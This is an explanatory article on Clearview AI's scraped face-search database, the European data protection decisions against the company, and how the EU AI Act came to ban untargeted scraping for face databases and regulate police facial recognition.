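# Clearview AI and the EU ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping

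## Clearview's face database and the first European cases, 2020 to 2024

Clearview AI is an American company that sells police forces a search engine for faces. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded it in New York in 2017, and it has since copied tens of billions of photos from social networks, news sites and other public web pages. An officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

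Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping means copying material automatically, and it is untargeted when the software gathers as many images as possible without looking for a particular person or group.

Clearview is the best-known example of a company building a face database by untargeted scraping. It is less clear how far the company caused the EU ban, or how far the ban applies to a business with no office in Europe. In the five years before the ban took effect, European regulators could rely only on older data protection law against Clearview, and they did so repeatedly.

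### How the system works

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, describes the system in detail in its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022).

The process starts with a crawler, a program that visits one web page after another. It copies every image with a face in it from millions of sites, including social networks, blogs, company staff pages, press articles and stills from YouTube videos. On a social network, it takes whatever a visitor can see without logging in. It collects images of children too, and skips only a few hundred addresses, which belong to popular "adult" sites.

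Software then measures the face in each photo and computes a face template, a list of numbers that can be compared with other templates. Clearview stores the templates in a searchable index with the photos and their web addresses. Some photos also contain metadata about where they were taken.

When an officer uploads a picture, perhaps a frame from a security camera, the software computes a template from it in the same way and searches for stored templates that are similar enough. The officer sees the matching photos, each with a link. Officers identify the person largely through these links, which may lead to a social media account or a newspaper story. A match can be wrong, because the software measures only how similar two templates are.

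In May 2021 Clearview was advertising a database of more than 3 billion images, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a campaign group's record of its own case. The company claimed 10 billion that October, and the CNIL counted over 20 billion a year later. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), which summarises a Dutch decision of May 2024, gives a figure of more than 30 billion. By 2026 the database had passed 70 billion. These figures are for images, and one person may appear in hundreds of them.

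### Police use in Europe

The New York Times made Clearview widely known on 18 January 2020. Four days later Renew Europe (2020), the liberal group in the European Parliament, asked for urgent guidance on the app from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

The EDPB (2020) replied on 10 June with an opinion on police use. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's separate data protection rules for criminal justice, police may use biometric data (body measurements such as face templates) to identify someone only where a law provides for it, where it is strictly necessary, and with safeguards. Police can sometimes meet those conditions when they compare a face with an official database set up by law.

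The EDPB considered Clearview "fundamentally different" because an officer who used it would give police data to a private company outside the EU and match it against a collection unconnected with any investigation. The EDPB doubted that any European or national law allowed this. It thought that a database filled indiscriminately would probably fail the test of strict necessity. It also noted that each upload sent personal data to the United States, which the directive permits only under further conditions. It concluded that police use would "likely not be consistent" with EU law. The wording was cautious because the opinion was preliminary and only national authorities can investigate individual cases.

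Sweden's regulator, IMY, fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in February 2021, according to the EDPB's *Swedish DPA* (2021). The police appealed to the administrative court in Stockholm. They argued that a handful of their 33,000 employees had tried Clearview's free app without asking their managers, and had cropped the pictures so that outsiders could learn nothing about the context. They also argued that comparing faces can be absolutely necessary to find an abused child.

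The court, Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021), dismissed the appeal that September. It held the police responsible for what their staff did, whether or not anyone had approved it. The court could not conclude that the searches had been necessary, because nobody had made a legal assessment beforehand and the police could give few details of how officers had used the data. It did not rule out that such a search might sometimes be necessary. The court also held it against the police that they had matched faces with material taken unfiltered from the open internet.

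In a similar case in Finland, a unit of the National Bureau of Investigation that works against child sexual abuse tried Clearview in early 2020 to identify possible victims. The EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021) recounts that the National Police Board, which was legally responsible, had not approved the trial and learned of it from BuzzFeed News. The unit had not checked how long Clearview would keep the pictures or whether it could pass them on. In September 2021 the deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the board and ordered it to inform the people concerned, where it could identify them, and to ask Clearview to erase the data.

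The most detailed account comes from Belgium. Its watchdog for police data, the COC, presented its findings to a parliamentary committee, and *Enquête de contrôle de l’Organe de contrôle de l’information policière* (Chanson, 2022) reports the hearing. Two federal investigators had first used Clearview in October 2019 at a task force on child abuse at Europol, the EU's police agency. They ran 78 searches, none of which produced a useful result for a Belgian investigation. The COC had to rely on the investigators' own account for this, because the police systems had logged nothing. The federal police had told the COC in May 2020 that they knew of no such use. They began a serious internal inquiry only after BuzzFeed News named them in August 2021.

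The two investigators had thought of Clearview as a kind of Google search. The COC disagreed because the investigators had sent police photos, including some of victims, to a foreign company, and the police could no longer control what happened to the photos. It found the use unlawful and warned that any future use would be unlawful too.

The COC also distinguished between searching Clearview's database and building it, a distinction that matters for the later ban. It classed a search as targeted, since the officer is looking for one particular person. The untargeted part is the earlier collection, for which the company is responsible.

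### The complaints and decisions against the company

Clearview's collection comes under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Anyone who handles personal data needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent. The law gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people.

In an early case, the activist Matthias Marx complained to Hamburg's data protection authority, which ordered Clearview to delete the template of his face. Clearview deleted only his data, according to *About ClearviewAI’s mockery of human rights*, an overview by Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil society groups that campaigns against biometric mass surveillance.

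On 27 May 2021 four privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in five European countries. Privacy International complained to the data protection authorities in France and in Britain, where the authority's fine led to a separate and longer dispute. The Hermes Center filed in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb in Austria. The groups argued that Clearview had no legal ground for its collection. The GDPR relaxes its protection of sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the groups maintained that this exception does not cover faces scraped from the web.

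All the authorities found against Clearview. The Dutch regulator, which opened its own investigation, later did the same.

| Country and date | Main findings | Fine | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 10 February 2022 | No legal ground; breaches of transparency and of limits on purpose and storage; no EU representative | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing, erase the data, appoint a representative |
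| Greece, 13 July 2022 | Unlawful processing | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data |
| France, 17 October 2022 | No legal ground; failures over access and erasure requests; no cooperation | €20 million, then €5.2 million in April 2023 | Stop collecting without a legal ground, delete the data |
| Austria, 10 May 2023 | Unlawful processing | None | No general ban |
| Netherlands, 16 May 2024 | No legal ground; unlawful use of biometric data; failure to inform people or answer access requests; no EU representative | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations |

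The Italian entries come from the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) and the Dutch ones from the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Privacy International reports the Greek and Austrian outcomes. The Austrian authority left open the possibility of a later fine or general ban.

Before the French regulator, the CNIL, could find that Clearview had breached the GDPR, it had to establish that the law applied to the American company. The GDPR can apply to a company outside the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. The CNIL reasoned that a search result amounts to a profile because it gathers a person's photos together with the pages around them, which may reveal habits, opinions or religion. Anyone who repeats the search later can see what has changed. The CNIL held that Clearview need not intend to monitor anybody, as long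 as its processing is related to monitoring.

The CNIL then considered the possible legal grounds. Clearview had no consent from the people in the photos, no contract with them and no public task. That left "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the company's interests against the rights of the people affected. The CNIL accepted that people who post photos can expect strangers to look at them, but said they cannot reasonably expect the photos to be used in a face search engine that most of them have never heard of. It gave Clearview's commercial interest little weight against so large an intrusion, and the fact that the customers were police did not change this. The Dutch authority also rejected legitimate interests as a ground.

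People who tried to use their rights got little from Clearview. One French complainant had to send seven letters and wait more than four months to get a partial answer about her own data.

### Clearview's defence and the problem of enforcement

In the French proceedings, Clearview answered part of a questionnaire in 2020, ignored an order and two reminders, and sent nobody to the hearing. It publicly disputed the outcome on the grounds that the CNIL had no jurisdiction, as Biometric Update reported in *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*.

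Clearview again argued, in response to the Dutch fine, that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no place of business or customers in the EU (Biometric Update, *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*). Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024). However, the Dutch regulator said Clearview had lost the right to appeal because it had not lodged an objection.

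Clearview's lack of European customers matters less legally than the company suggests, because the monitoring test depends on where the people in the photos are, regardless of where the buyers are. Clearview has a better argument that it does not monitor anyone, since its customers choose whom to search for and when. The CNIL's answer relies on a broad reading of "related to", and British tribunals later had to address the same question.

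Clearview also said in 2022 that it could not tell which of the people in its database live in France. This objection has some force, because a photo of a face does not show where the person lives, and no single authority could order the whole database deleted. Clearview has no EU headquarters, so no lead regulator acts for the entire Union, and each national authority can rule only for its own territory. But Clearview created this difficulty by collecting photos indiscriminately. It also holds web addresses and some location data, which would allow at least a rough sorting, and it could always stop collecting.

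Mulcaire's claim that enforcement was impossible was the more serious challenge. The CNIL gave Clearview two months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) reports that the CNIL demanded €5.2 million in April 2023. That is 52 days of penalties. With this sum, the fines in the table total €95.7 million. Press reports had valued the company at about €130 million in early 2021.

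Collecting the fines is difficult because regulators normally go after a company's bank accounts or offices, and Clearview had neither within their reach. Catherine Jasserand, the researcher featured in Biometric Update's *Researcher explores Clearview facial recognition GDPR allegations and enforcement*, asked how anyone could compel the company to obey authorities in countries where it has no presence. The United States has no federal law on recognising foreign judgments, so individual states decide whether to recognise them. Enforcing deletion is harder still, because a European authority cannot simply inspect an American company's servers.

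By September 2024 Clearview had paid neither the French nor the Greek fine, and it had not changed its practices after the Dutch investigation, according to Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024). The Dutch authority threatened up to €5.1 million in further penalties if the violations continued. It also warned that Clearview may not be used by Dutch organisations, which, unlike the company, have offices and bank accounts in the Netherlands.

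## How the scraping ban entered the Parliament's text, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month before the four privacy groups filed their complaints against Clearview. The proposal's short list of forbidden AI practices included police use of live facial recognition but nothing about scraping.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission used the term remote biometric identification (RBI) for identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Real-time RBI happens live or without significant delay, for example when cameras at a station check every passer-by against a list of suspects. In post RBI, police make the comparison later, on recorded images.

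The Commission's wording survives next to each of the amendments that the European Parliament (2023) adopted two years later. The Commission wanted to ban police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects of the 32 types of offence on the European arrest warrant list, if the maximum sentence was at least three years

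A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, though in urgent cases police could request approval afterwards. Each country also had to pass its own law before its police could rely on an exception.

This ban would not have covered a Clearview search, because an officer normally starts from a picture taken earlier. The closest category was post RBI, which the Commission classed as high-risk. High-risk systems remain legal but must meet requirements, which for RBI included logging and human oversight. The Commission paid little attention to where the faces in a police database come from. In a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law but creates no duties), it asked that the database be "appropriate for each use case".

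Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, warned that the proposal could lead to weaker regulation in practice, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation*. She was concerned about maximum harmonisation, which means that national rules can be neither weaker nor stricter than the EU's. The Commission intended the act to stop member states from restricting AI unless the act allowed them to. Edwards pointed out that the act also left gaps, including private and online spaces. A country might then be unable to forbid something that the EU had not dealt with.

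The danger was smaller for face databases than for many other uses of AI. The Commission also stated that biometric identification not covered by the ban must still comply with data protection law, so the GDPR cases against Clearview could continue.

The police ban was also weak because it covered only the use of real-time RBI, not its sale. A European company could have gone on selling live recognition systems. The Commission's bans on manipulative AI and on social scoring covered both sale and use.

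### The Reclaim Your Face campaign

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition against biometric mass surveillance, had 76 member organisations by 2022, including the digital rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. Its partners included Amnesty International and Football Supporters Europe. Privacy International, the Hermes Center and Homo Digitalis, three of the four groups that complained about Clearview in May 2021, belong to the coalition.

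Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* describes the coalition's lobbying. The coalition credited civil society with the Commission's decision to restrict remote biometric identification at all, but considered the restriction weak. Police could still identify a journalist from recordings hours or months later. Shops, local councils and universities could keep using live recognition, because the ban applied only to police. The coalition also feared that the exceptions would serve as a "blueprint" for the surveillance the act was supposed to prevent.

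In the months before members of the European Parliament (MEPs) proposed their changes to the act, campaigners met many of them and organised an open letter. They made five demands:

1. Extend the ban to all public and private actors.
2. Cover post RBI as well as real-time RBI.
3. Delete the exceptions.
4. Stop discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their bodily features.
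5. Deal properly with emotion recognition.

Scraping was not among the five. The coalition concentrated on what happens to people in front of a camera, and its demands did not address how face databases were built.

Other groups were lobbying too. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions, says that 123 organisations signed a statement in November 2021 with nine recommendations on the AI Act.

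Reclaim Your Face also ran a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must respond to if a million people sign it. Only tens of thousands signed, but campaigners still urged MEPs to listen to them.

The petition is poor evidence of what the public wanted, because it counts only people whom the campaign reached and who already agreed with it. The low total does not show that most Europeans were indifferent to facial recognition, since many may never have heard of the petition. Only a survey of a representative sample could show what most of them thought.

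### The resolution of October 2021

The Parliament addressed Clearview before it began amending the AI Act. On 6 October 2021 it passed a resolution on the use of AI by police and courts, by 377 votes to 248 with 62 abstentions. Such a resolution is not law, but it records the Parliament's opinion and puts pressure on the Commission. The civil liberties committee, which prepared the resolution, had held a hearing on the subject in February 2020, a month after the New York Times article about Clearview.

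In paragraph 28 of *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), the European Parliament expressed "great concern" that police and intelligence services were using private face databases, and named Clearview, with its three billion pictures, as its example. It described the pictures as "collected illegally", although no EU data protection authority had yet fined the company. It also recalled the EDPB's doubts about police use.

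In this paragraph, the Parliament asked member states to require their police to disclose whether they used Clearview or an equivalent product. The request was practical, since police leaders in Finland and Belgium had learned of their own officers' searches from BuzzFeed News. The Parliament also called for "a ban on the use of private facial recognition databases in law enforcement".

Such a ban would have applied to Clearview's customers, so the company could have gone on collecting faces and selling access to anyone except European police. But the ban would have been much easier to enforce than orders against the company. The request was also broad enough, taken literally, to stop police from using a private database even if everyone in it had consented.

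MEPs voted on the whole resolution, which also called for a moratorium on most police facial recognition and opposed software that predicts who will commit a crime. The 248 votes against therefore do not show how many MEPs disagreed about Clearview.

### The amendments of June 2022

The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared responsibility for the AI Act. Each had a rapporteur, an MEP who drafts the committee's position and later negotiates for the Parliament. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. They presented their draft report on 20 April 2022 (European Parliament, 2022). Biometric Update's *EU committees propose strengthened AI Act tougher on biometric surveillance* reports that they widened the definition of biometrics to include behaviour.

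Other committee members then proposed their own amendments. By mid-June there were more than 2,900 in total, hundreds of them about biometrics. According to Reclaim Your Face, dozens of MEPs proposed two further bans: one on police use of private biometric databases, which the Parliament had requested in 2021, and one on anyone creating biometric databases by mass or untargeted methods, such as scraping the internet or CCTV footage.

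A scraping ban appears in the history of the act at this point. The coalition welcomed both bans as protection against "services like Clearview AI". This was the coalition's own explanation, and it did not name the MEPs behind the bans or quote their reasons. It said MEPs had proposed the bans in addition to its own five demands, so by its account the scraping ban did not result directly from its lobbying on the act.

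Not every MEP who opposed live facial recognition also proposed a ban on scraping. *Activities of Samira RAFAELA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on the MEP-tracking site Parltrack, lists the amendments of Samira Rafaela, a Dutch member of the liberal group. She proposed deleting all three police exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. She also wanted to ban predictive policing, lie detectors at borders and the automated monitoring of private messages. She proposed no ban on scraping or on police use of private databases.

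The coalition counted 177 MEPs, about a quarter of the Parliament, in favour of a stronger ban on RBI. Only 43 of them had put forward amendments, and the others belonged to political groups whose representatives had done so. The total appears to combine 24 MEPs who wanted a complete ban, whom the coalition treated as representing 158, with 18 who wanted a complete ban on real-time RBI only and one who wanted to remove the exceptions.

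Still, opposition was limited at this stage. Three members of the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, wanted to allow RBI as a high-risk use. Another 14 MEPs accepted a ban but wanted it less strict. Benifei supported a complete ban. Tudorache, who had said a year earlier that prohibition was the wrong approach, now accepted all the coalition's demands except the one on post RBI.

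### The votes of May and June 2023

Political groups in the Parliament usually merge rival amendments into compromises before they vote. In May 2023 the two committees approved a text that included the scraping ban and banned real-time RBI in public spaces outright. Computer Weekly reported that they also banned post RBI, but let police use it to prosecute serious crimes. The committees added bans on predictive policing, biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition in several settings. The committees' report to the full European Parliament (2023) followed on 22 May.

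The EPP tried and failed to restore exceptions for the police when the full Parliament voted on 14 June, and the adopted amendments delete all three of the Commission's exceptions. The Parliament then approved its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This majority is weak evidence of support for the scraping ban, because the ban was one clause in hundreds of amendments.

Sources describe that clause differently. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release issued after the committee vote, described a ban on scraping "biometric data from social media or CCTV footage". The Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an online summary of the legislative procedure, uses the same phrase. However, eucrim's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, an article in a journal of European criminal law, refers to "facial images from the Internet". This difference doesn't by itself show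 that MEPs changed the clause between May and June.

The text that the European Parliament adopted in June contains both phrases. Recital 26b, which gives the reason for the ban, mentions biometric data from social media. The ban itself, then numbered Article 5(1)(db), covers "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". The different summaries therefore do not prove that anyone rewrote the ban.

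The version in the article covers Clearview's method better. If the article had prohibited only the scraping of biometric data, the company could have argued that it scrapes only pictures and computes the face templates afterwards. "The internet" also covers the many sites other than social networks where Clearview collects pictures.

The other ban from June 2022, on police use of private databases, is missing from the Parliament's list of prohibited practices. Between 2021 and 2023 the Parliament had exchanged one answer to Clearview for another:

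| Text | Ban on police use of private face databases | Ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No | No |
| Parliament resolution, October 2021 | Requested | No |
| MEPs' amendments, June 2022 | Proposed | Proposed |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | No | Yes |

The Parliament's restriction on post RBI would have filled part of the gap. Police could have analysed recorded footage of public spaces only with a judge's permission, and only for a targeted search connected with a serious crime that had already happened. This could have applied to an officer who took a face from a street camera and looked it up in Clearview. It would probably not have applied to the child abuse investigations in which Finnish and Belgian officers had tried the app, because pictures of abuse rarely come from cameras in public places.

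### Evidence of Clearview's influence

The best evidence that Clearview prompted the scraping ban is the Parliament's 2021 resolution. It named Clearview and no other face search company, described how Clearview had obtained its pictures, and asked for a legal remedy. Eight months later, MEPs proposed adding that remedy and the scraping ban to the AI Act. When Reclaim Your Face explained the purpose of both measures to its supporters, it mentioned no service other than Clearview.

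The timing also fits, since the privacy groups' complaints, the resolution and the first fine against the company all came between the Commission's proposal and the amendments. But the Commission already knew about Clearview when it made its proposal in April 2021, because the liberal group had asked it for guidance more than a year earlier, and it still proposed no ban on scraping. It may have thought that the GDPR was enough. If so, the cases against Clearview, which showed how little the company cared about the GDPR, gave MEPs a reason to disagree.

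The ban is consistent with the data protection authorities' decisions on Clearview, as the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, notes. This does not prove that the decisions led to the ban, because any ban on building face databases from the web would seem aimed at Clearview.

PimEyes, a face search engine open to the general public, would fit the wording about as well as Clearview. A ban that applies to everyone, not only to companies serving police, even suits PimEyes better than the 2021 request did. But neither the resolution nor the coalition's account of the amendments mentions PimEyes. Some MEPs may have had it in mind, but the evidence for its influence is much weaker than the evidence for Clearview's.

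A more serious rival explanation is that the ban came from general concern about surveillance. In Recital 26b the Parliament justified the ban by saying that such scraping adds to "the feeling of mass surveillance" and can seriously violate fundamental rights, including privacy, but it named no company. The ban also covers CCTV footage, which regulators had not identified as a source of Clearview's database. Whoever added CCTV was thinking of a wider problem, perhaps police or shop owners turning their own recordings into a face database.

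These two explanations are compatible. Many MEPs wanted to limit biometric surveillance regardless of Clearview, and the AI Act gave them a chance to do so. But that concern alone led mainly to demands about cameras in public spaces, as the coalition's five demands and Rafaela's amendments show. Clearview is the most likely reason that MEPs also turned to the databases. The evidence for this remains circumstantial without a statement from the MEPs who drafted the scraping ban, and the ban they wrote was broader than Clearview's business. The Parliament had requested a ban on police use of private databases explicitly with Clearview in mind, but that ban was not in the text put to the vote in June 2023.

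## The negotiations over police facial recognition and their result, 2023 to 2026

To become law, the scraping ban had to survive the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settle a final text. Police facial recognition was one of the largest obstacles in these talks, and by November 2023 the negotiators had linked the scraping ban to it.

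### The opening positions

The Parliament entered the talks with its position of June 2023, which would ban real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in public spaces and allow the police only narrow use of retrospective ("post") RBI. The governments wanted exceptions for the police and room for predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv. But the governments were not united, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for campaigners, names Germany and Austria as the ones that warned most about live recognition.

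The argument for exceptions is that police sometimes need to find a person immediately. If someone abducts a child, or if an attacker whose face the police know is heading for a crowded place, searching recordings a week later is too late. Officers already use photographs to look for missing people in stations, and software can monitor every entrance at once. A complete ban would forbid even a search for one named child that a judge had approved for one afternoon. Recital 33 of the final Act, which SpringLex reproduces, follows this reasoning and accepts live recognition where police strictly need it for a public interest that outweighs the risks.

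Opponents of police facial recognition argue that the software has to measure every passing face to find one, so thousands of people who have done nothing wrong lose the anonymity they normally have in a crowd. Some may stay away from demonstrations as a result. The legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the fear of being identified can outlast the event, because police may identify people from recordings months afterwards.

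The software also makes mistakes. EDRi reports that in London pilots it repeatedly misidentified people, especially Black men, and was right only about 19% of the time. This figure probably describes the alerts, not all the faces scanned, and newer software may do better. But false alarms remain a problem even for good software, because wanted people are rare. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Even if a suspect is among them and the software recognises him, about 100 of the 101 alerts will be wrong.

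Much of the disagreement is about infrastructure. Police who want to find an abducted child within the hour need cameras and software in place before anyone disappears. Supporters of exceptions can call this ordinary preparation. EDRi objects to such permanent systems, which could also scan a crowd on any other day.

### The bargain of November and December 2023

In November 2023 Biometric Update reported that the Parliament was considering a draft compromise. It would accept real-time remote biometric identification for a few police purposes, and in return the Act would ban untargeted scraping for face databases, emotion recognition at work and in education, and software that infers private matters such as sexuality or voting from bodily features. Predictive policing was still undecided.

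The negotiators reached a deal late on Friday 8 December, after three days of talks, as Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported. They settled the technical details in February 2024, and the Parliament passed the law in March, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The member states gave their final approval in May.

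| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Draft, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of real-time RBI | Three exceptions | No exceptions | Three exceptions | Three exceptions |
| Offences that justify a search for suspects | 32 types, maximum sentence of at least 3 years | None | Shorter list, at least 5 years | 16 types, at least 4 years |
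| Approval in urgent cases | Afterwards, no fixed deadline | Not applicable | Within 48 hours | Request within 24 hours |
| Untargeted scraping for face databases | No ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

The Parliament gave up its main demand but got tighter exceptions than the Commission had proposed, with half as many offences and a deadline for urgent requests. MEPs had already voted in June for the bans the Parliament received "in return", so the governments' concession was to leave them in.

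The Parliament also lost most of its restriction on post RBI. In December, Biometric Update described the deal as allowing post RBI only in searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. The provision that became law refers to "a criminal offence", without the word "serious". It is unclear whether the negotiators removed the word during the technical work or the early summaries overstated the restriction.

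The negotiations left the scraping ban without an exception for the police. The reason can only be inferred, because the negotiators met behind closed doors and the press reports focus on drafts and outcomes. The account of a trade comes from Euractiv at second hand. It does not specify who proposed the trade or whether any government asked for a police exception to the ban.

The most likely explanation for the ban's survival is that it barely restricted what governments wanted their police to do, which was to compare faces with watch lists and official databases that do not depend on scraping the web. Clearview's database was already a legal risk for police, and a government asking for an exception would have had to defend a method that several national regulators had punished. If this is right, the Clearview cases helped both to put the ban in the text and to keep it there.

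The wording of the ban became slightly stronger. The November draft would have banned "untargeted and wide-scale" scraping. The final Act omits "wide-scale", which avoids disputes over how much scraping counts as wide-scale.

### The final rules

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act bans police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly need it for one of three purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the exact wording of the second and third:

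- a targeted search for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and human trafficking, or for missing people
- preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable
- finding or identifying a suspect of one of the 16 listed types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

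Police also need a national law that permits the purpose. A country may permit all, some or none of the three purposes, and if it has passed no such law, the ban applies there without exception.

A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and normally register the system in an EU database, according to Recital 34 (copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The recital keeps the Commission's vague wording that the reference database should be "appropriate". Apart from the scraping ban, the Act therefore contains little about where the faces in such a database may come from.

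The conditions on post RBI are weaker. Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out, has no list of offences and no minimum sentence. Police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and they need not show that the case was urgent. They may not search in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They also may not base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone. They must record each use in the police file and report once a year to the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act.

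Police need no authorisation to use post RBI for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. An officer who has a picture of an unknown robber and wants a name is making an initial identification, which is the kind of search Clearview sells. Article 26 would not require a judge's authorisation for that search. Data protection law still applies, so the EDPB's doubts about police use of Clearview remain as relevant as they were in 2020.

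Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, so an intelligence service could run live recognition without meeting any of these conditions. The campaign group EDRi argues that the EU's treaties do not allow such a broad exclusion. The real-time ban also applies only to law enforcement. EDRi reads Recital 39 as confirming that the GDPR already forbids shops, local councils and everyone else to use RBI, but the Act contains no explicit ban for them.

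### One suspect, two procedures

Suppose police are looking for a man who robbed a jeweller at gunpoint. They have his name and photo, and an informant tells them he will take a train from the central station on Friday.

To look for the suspect live, the police first need a national law that permits real-time remote biometric identification for suspects of armed robbery. Armed robbery is on the Act's list, and the maximum sentence will normally exceed four years. The police must also assess the effect on other passengers, register the system and ask a judge for approval. They have to limit the search to a particular time and place, and the informant's tip helps them do that. They could not leave the system running all month in the hope that he turns up. If the tip arrives an hour before the train leaves, they can switch the system on and apply to the judge within 24 hours.

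If the police want to know whether the suspect was at the station last week, they can run the recordings through the software immediately and request authorisation up to 48 hours later. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. If they have a picture of the robber but no name, they may not need authorisation.

The difference is greater for minor crimes. Police could not use real-time RBI to find a pickpocket, because ordinary theft is not on the list. Article 26 would let them search last week's footage for the same person if the search was strictly necessary for the investigation.

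Negotiators evidently considered live recognition the greater danger. Giannini and Tas question this in Verfassungsblog, because recognition on recorded footage (post RBI) can draw on far more material and police have more time to analyse it. A live system shows where someone is now, while a search through months of recordings could reconstruct where that person has been, including at meetings and protests that took place before the police had any interest in them. But only live recognition can lead officers to stop someone on the spot because of a false match.

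### The charge that the Act legalises live recognition

EDRi called the result a step towards legalising live facial recognition in public, which it said no EU country had ever explicitly allowed. It also knew of no European data protection authority that had approved such use by police. On this view, the Parliament tried to ban a practice that was already close to illegal and ended up setting rules for its use. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, AlgorithmWatch complained that member states had left people without protection "where they would need it most". Business groups objected instead to the cost of complying with the Act as a whole.

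The negotiators said little publicly in reply. Benifei, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, said that the talks had been long and intense "but the effort was worth it". The Act's text supports a fuller defence. It does not itself authorise any police force to act, because each exception depends on a national law. Before 2024, a government that wanted live recognition would have faced no EU list of permitted purposes.

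Giannini and Tas identify a weakness in that defence. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police need a precise national law before they process biometric data, but several countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had merely copied the directive's general wording. Recital 38 of the AI Act gives the Act's rules on real-time remote biometric identification priority over the directive's article on biometric data, so the Act could in theory allow processing that the directive had prohibited. Giannini and Tas accept that new national laws could fix this, and as they read the Act, police cannot use its exceptions without such a law anyway.

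The charge is therefore too strong as a statement of law, but it is more convincing as a political prediction, because a government can present a law permitting live recognition as implementing a European act. EDRi had warned of this when it urged campaigners to turn to national parliaments.

### Italy and other countries

In the summer of 2026, Italy's government put forward a draft decree to implement the AI Act. The draft allowed police to identify suspects with AI video surveillance, but only after a crime, and to keep the recordings for up to seven days, as Pace reported in *Riconoscimento facciale, la commissione Affari europei della Camera ha rinviato il voto* (2026). It also permitted remote biometric identification in grave cases, such as terrorism or missing people, with approval from a judicial authority. Giulio Terzi di Sant'Agata, a senator from the governing Brothers of Italy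 party, defended the draft as a balanced way to implement the Act, though the Act does not require countries to permit live recognition.

The opposition mainly objected to collecting biometric data in advance from people not under suspicion, according to Barbera's *Riconoscimento facciale con l'IA, il governo accelera ma Pd e M5S insorgono* (2026). On 30 July a committee of the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote on the draft. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson had meanwhile said there was "a clear ban" on facial recognition in public spaces, and that the government had promised to respect EU law.

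The spokesperson's description was simpler than the law, which has three exceptions. The description was a fair warning against general monitoring of people's movements, but it was not enough to determine whether the Italian exceptions were too wide.

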